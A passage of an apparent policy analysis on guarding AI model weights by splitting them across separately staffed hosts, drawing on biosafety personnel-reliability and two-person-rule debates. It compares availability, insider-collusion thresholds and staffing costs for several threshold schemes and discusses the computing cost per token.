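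NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against such a programme. The board found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify a dangerous insider. It expected the burden to fall on honest researchers, and feared that the most talented young scientists would choose other fields or that the work would move abroad. It also warned that the programme might increase the danger by isolating the remaining researchers from their colleagues. The board preferred to strengthen the existing background checks and the sense of responsibility within each laboratory.

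The board also noted that fewer than 1% of applicants failed the existing federal check, which it took as a sign that laboratories were already screening people well. The low rate could also mean that the check misses people.

Part of the board's reasoning does not apply to model weights. Guarding a laboratory only partly protects against most pathogens, because a determined person can also collect them from soil or infected animals, whereas a secret model has no natural source. The warning about recruitment does apply, since engineers who can run large models have many other employers to choose from. Keeping custodians separate may deter fewer of them than intrusive testing would, because it limits their access to systems but does not require them to disclose more medical or psychological information.

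The directors of the main American maximum-containment laboratories opposed a two-person rule. LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues (2009) explain in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory* that two or more people usually work near each other during the day, so the rule would matter mostly in the evenings, at weekends and when one experiment finished before another. A colleague would then have to enter or stay in the laboratory only to watch. The directors thought this could cause accidents by distracting the person doing the work and making them hurry. They considered video monitoring cheaper, safer and more secure.

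Scientists at laboratories in five European countries responded with a letter, *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories* (Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues, 2009). A later article, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, describes both American and European scientists as strongly opposed to the rule. These scientists know the work well, but they would also have had to work under the rule. There was little independent evidence to settle the question. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that nobody had evaluated the cost, effectiveness or impact of personnel reliability programmes.

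The three hosts could adapt the directors' proposal by sharing one remote observer, who would watch the administrators' sessions and could cut them off but not log in. Four people would be on duty at any time instead of six, and the annual cost would fall from $6.5 million to $4.3 million. A theft would take four people, one administrator at each host and the observer. The saving would not be worthwhile if one observer could not follow three sessions properly. Ordinary cameras would not help, because they cannot show what leaves a server over the network.

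### The cost of needing every host

If a model needs three hosts that each work 99.5% of the time, it is available 0.995³, or 98.5%, of the time and down for about 131 hours a year. If any two hosts are enough, the model stops only when at least two are down together. The probability of this is

3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.000075,

so the model is available 99.99% of the time and down for about 39 minutes a year. Two colluding hosts can then also rebuild the weights.

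Adding hosts can improve availability without making theft easier, but it costs more. The table assumes separate pairs on duty around the clock at every host:

| Scheme | Expected downtime per year | Insiders needed for a theft | People employed | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 131 hours | 6 | 31 | $6.5 million |
| 2 of 3 | 39 minutes | 4 | 31 | $6.5 million |
| 3 of 5 | 39 seconds | 6 | 52 | $10.8 million |

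The two additional hosts in the 3-of-5 scheme cost $4.3 million a year in staff. A 3-of-3 scheme is down for 1.5% of the year. If the company loses 1.5% of its revenue from the model as a result, the additional hosts save more than they cost once that revenue exceeds about $290 million a year. This calculation does not include the protection they also give against an undetected overlap in staff.

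These figures assume that the hosts fail independently and that the software can keep running on whichever hosts remain. If one faulty update stopped every host for ten hours a year, the 2-of-3 scheme would be down for nearly 11 hours and the 3-of-5 scheme for ten. Separate suppliers and staggered updates would therefore improve availability as well as security, but they would cost more.

### Repairs, scarce specialists and exceptions

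Separate staffs can also make each host less reliable, because repairs have to wait for the right people. Suppose a host runs for 398 hours between faults and each repair takes two hours, which gives the 99.5% availability used above. If calling in a second administrator adds an hour to every repair, availability falls to 99.25%. A 3-of-3 scheme is then down for about 195 hours a year instead of 131, while a 2-of-3 scheme is down for about an hour and a half. Going without on-call administrators at night to save money is therefore a poor choice for a busy model that needs every host, but may be sensible for one that can run without one of them.

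Some faults involve several hosts, for example when two run incompatible versions of the software. A single engineer with access to all the hosts could compare their settings directly. Separate teams have to exchange descriptions and test results, and each may believe that the fault is at another host. Investigators of a suspected theft face the same difficulty. The hosts could agree in advance on logs that all the teams may read and that contain no part of a share.

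Recruiting enough specialists may be harder than raising the money. If each host needed ten or eleven engineers to maintain the equipment and a region had only 40 who could do it, the region could staff three hosts but not five. Refreshing the shares would let engineers move between hosts over time, but would not increase the number available at any one time.

These shortages create pressure to make exceptions. In 2020 PTI let its staff stand in for absent crypto officers, and the IACR lowered its threshold after losing one trustee's key. Managers at a weight host that is short of staff might likewise borrow an engineer from another host. One more trained administrator at each of three hosts would cost about $630,000 a year. Hosts that budgeted for the extra administrators from the start would have less reason to borrow staff in an emergency.

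### A separate bill for computing

Hosts need the same staff on duty however many questions customers ask, but the computing cost of running the model on shares rises with every token. Better cryptography directly reduces only the computing cost.

At the projected 27 minutes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, three hosts working on one answer at a time would produce about 19,500 tokens in a year. The staff alone would cost about $330 per token. If the computation became a thousand times faster, as in Liu and colleagues' optimistic estimate, the staff cost would fall to about 33 cents per token, still more than 60,000 times RAND's figure for the cost of computing a token with an unprotected model.

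The hosts could reduce the staff cost per token further by serving many customers at once, but they would need more machines, and eventually more people to maintain them. At current speeds, computing is a greater obstacle than staffing to running a divided model. If faster methods remove that obstacle, the hosts will still have to pay for separate teams.
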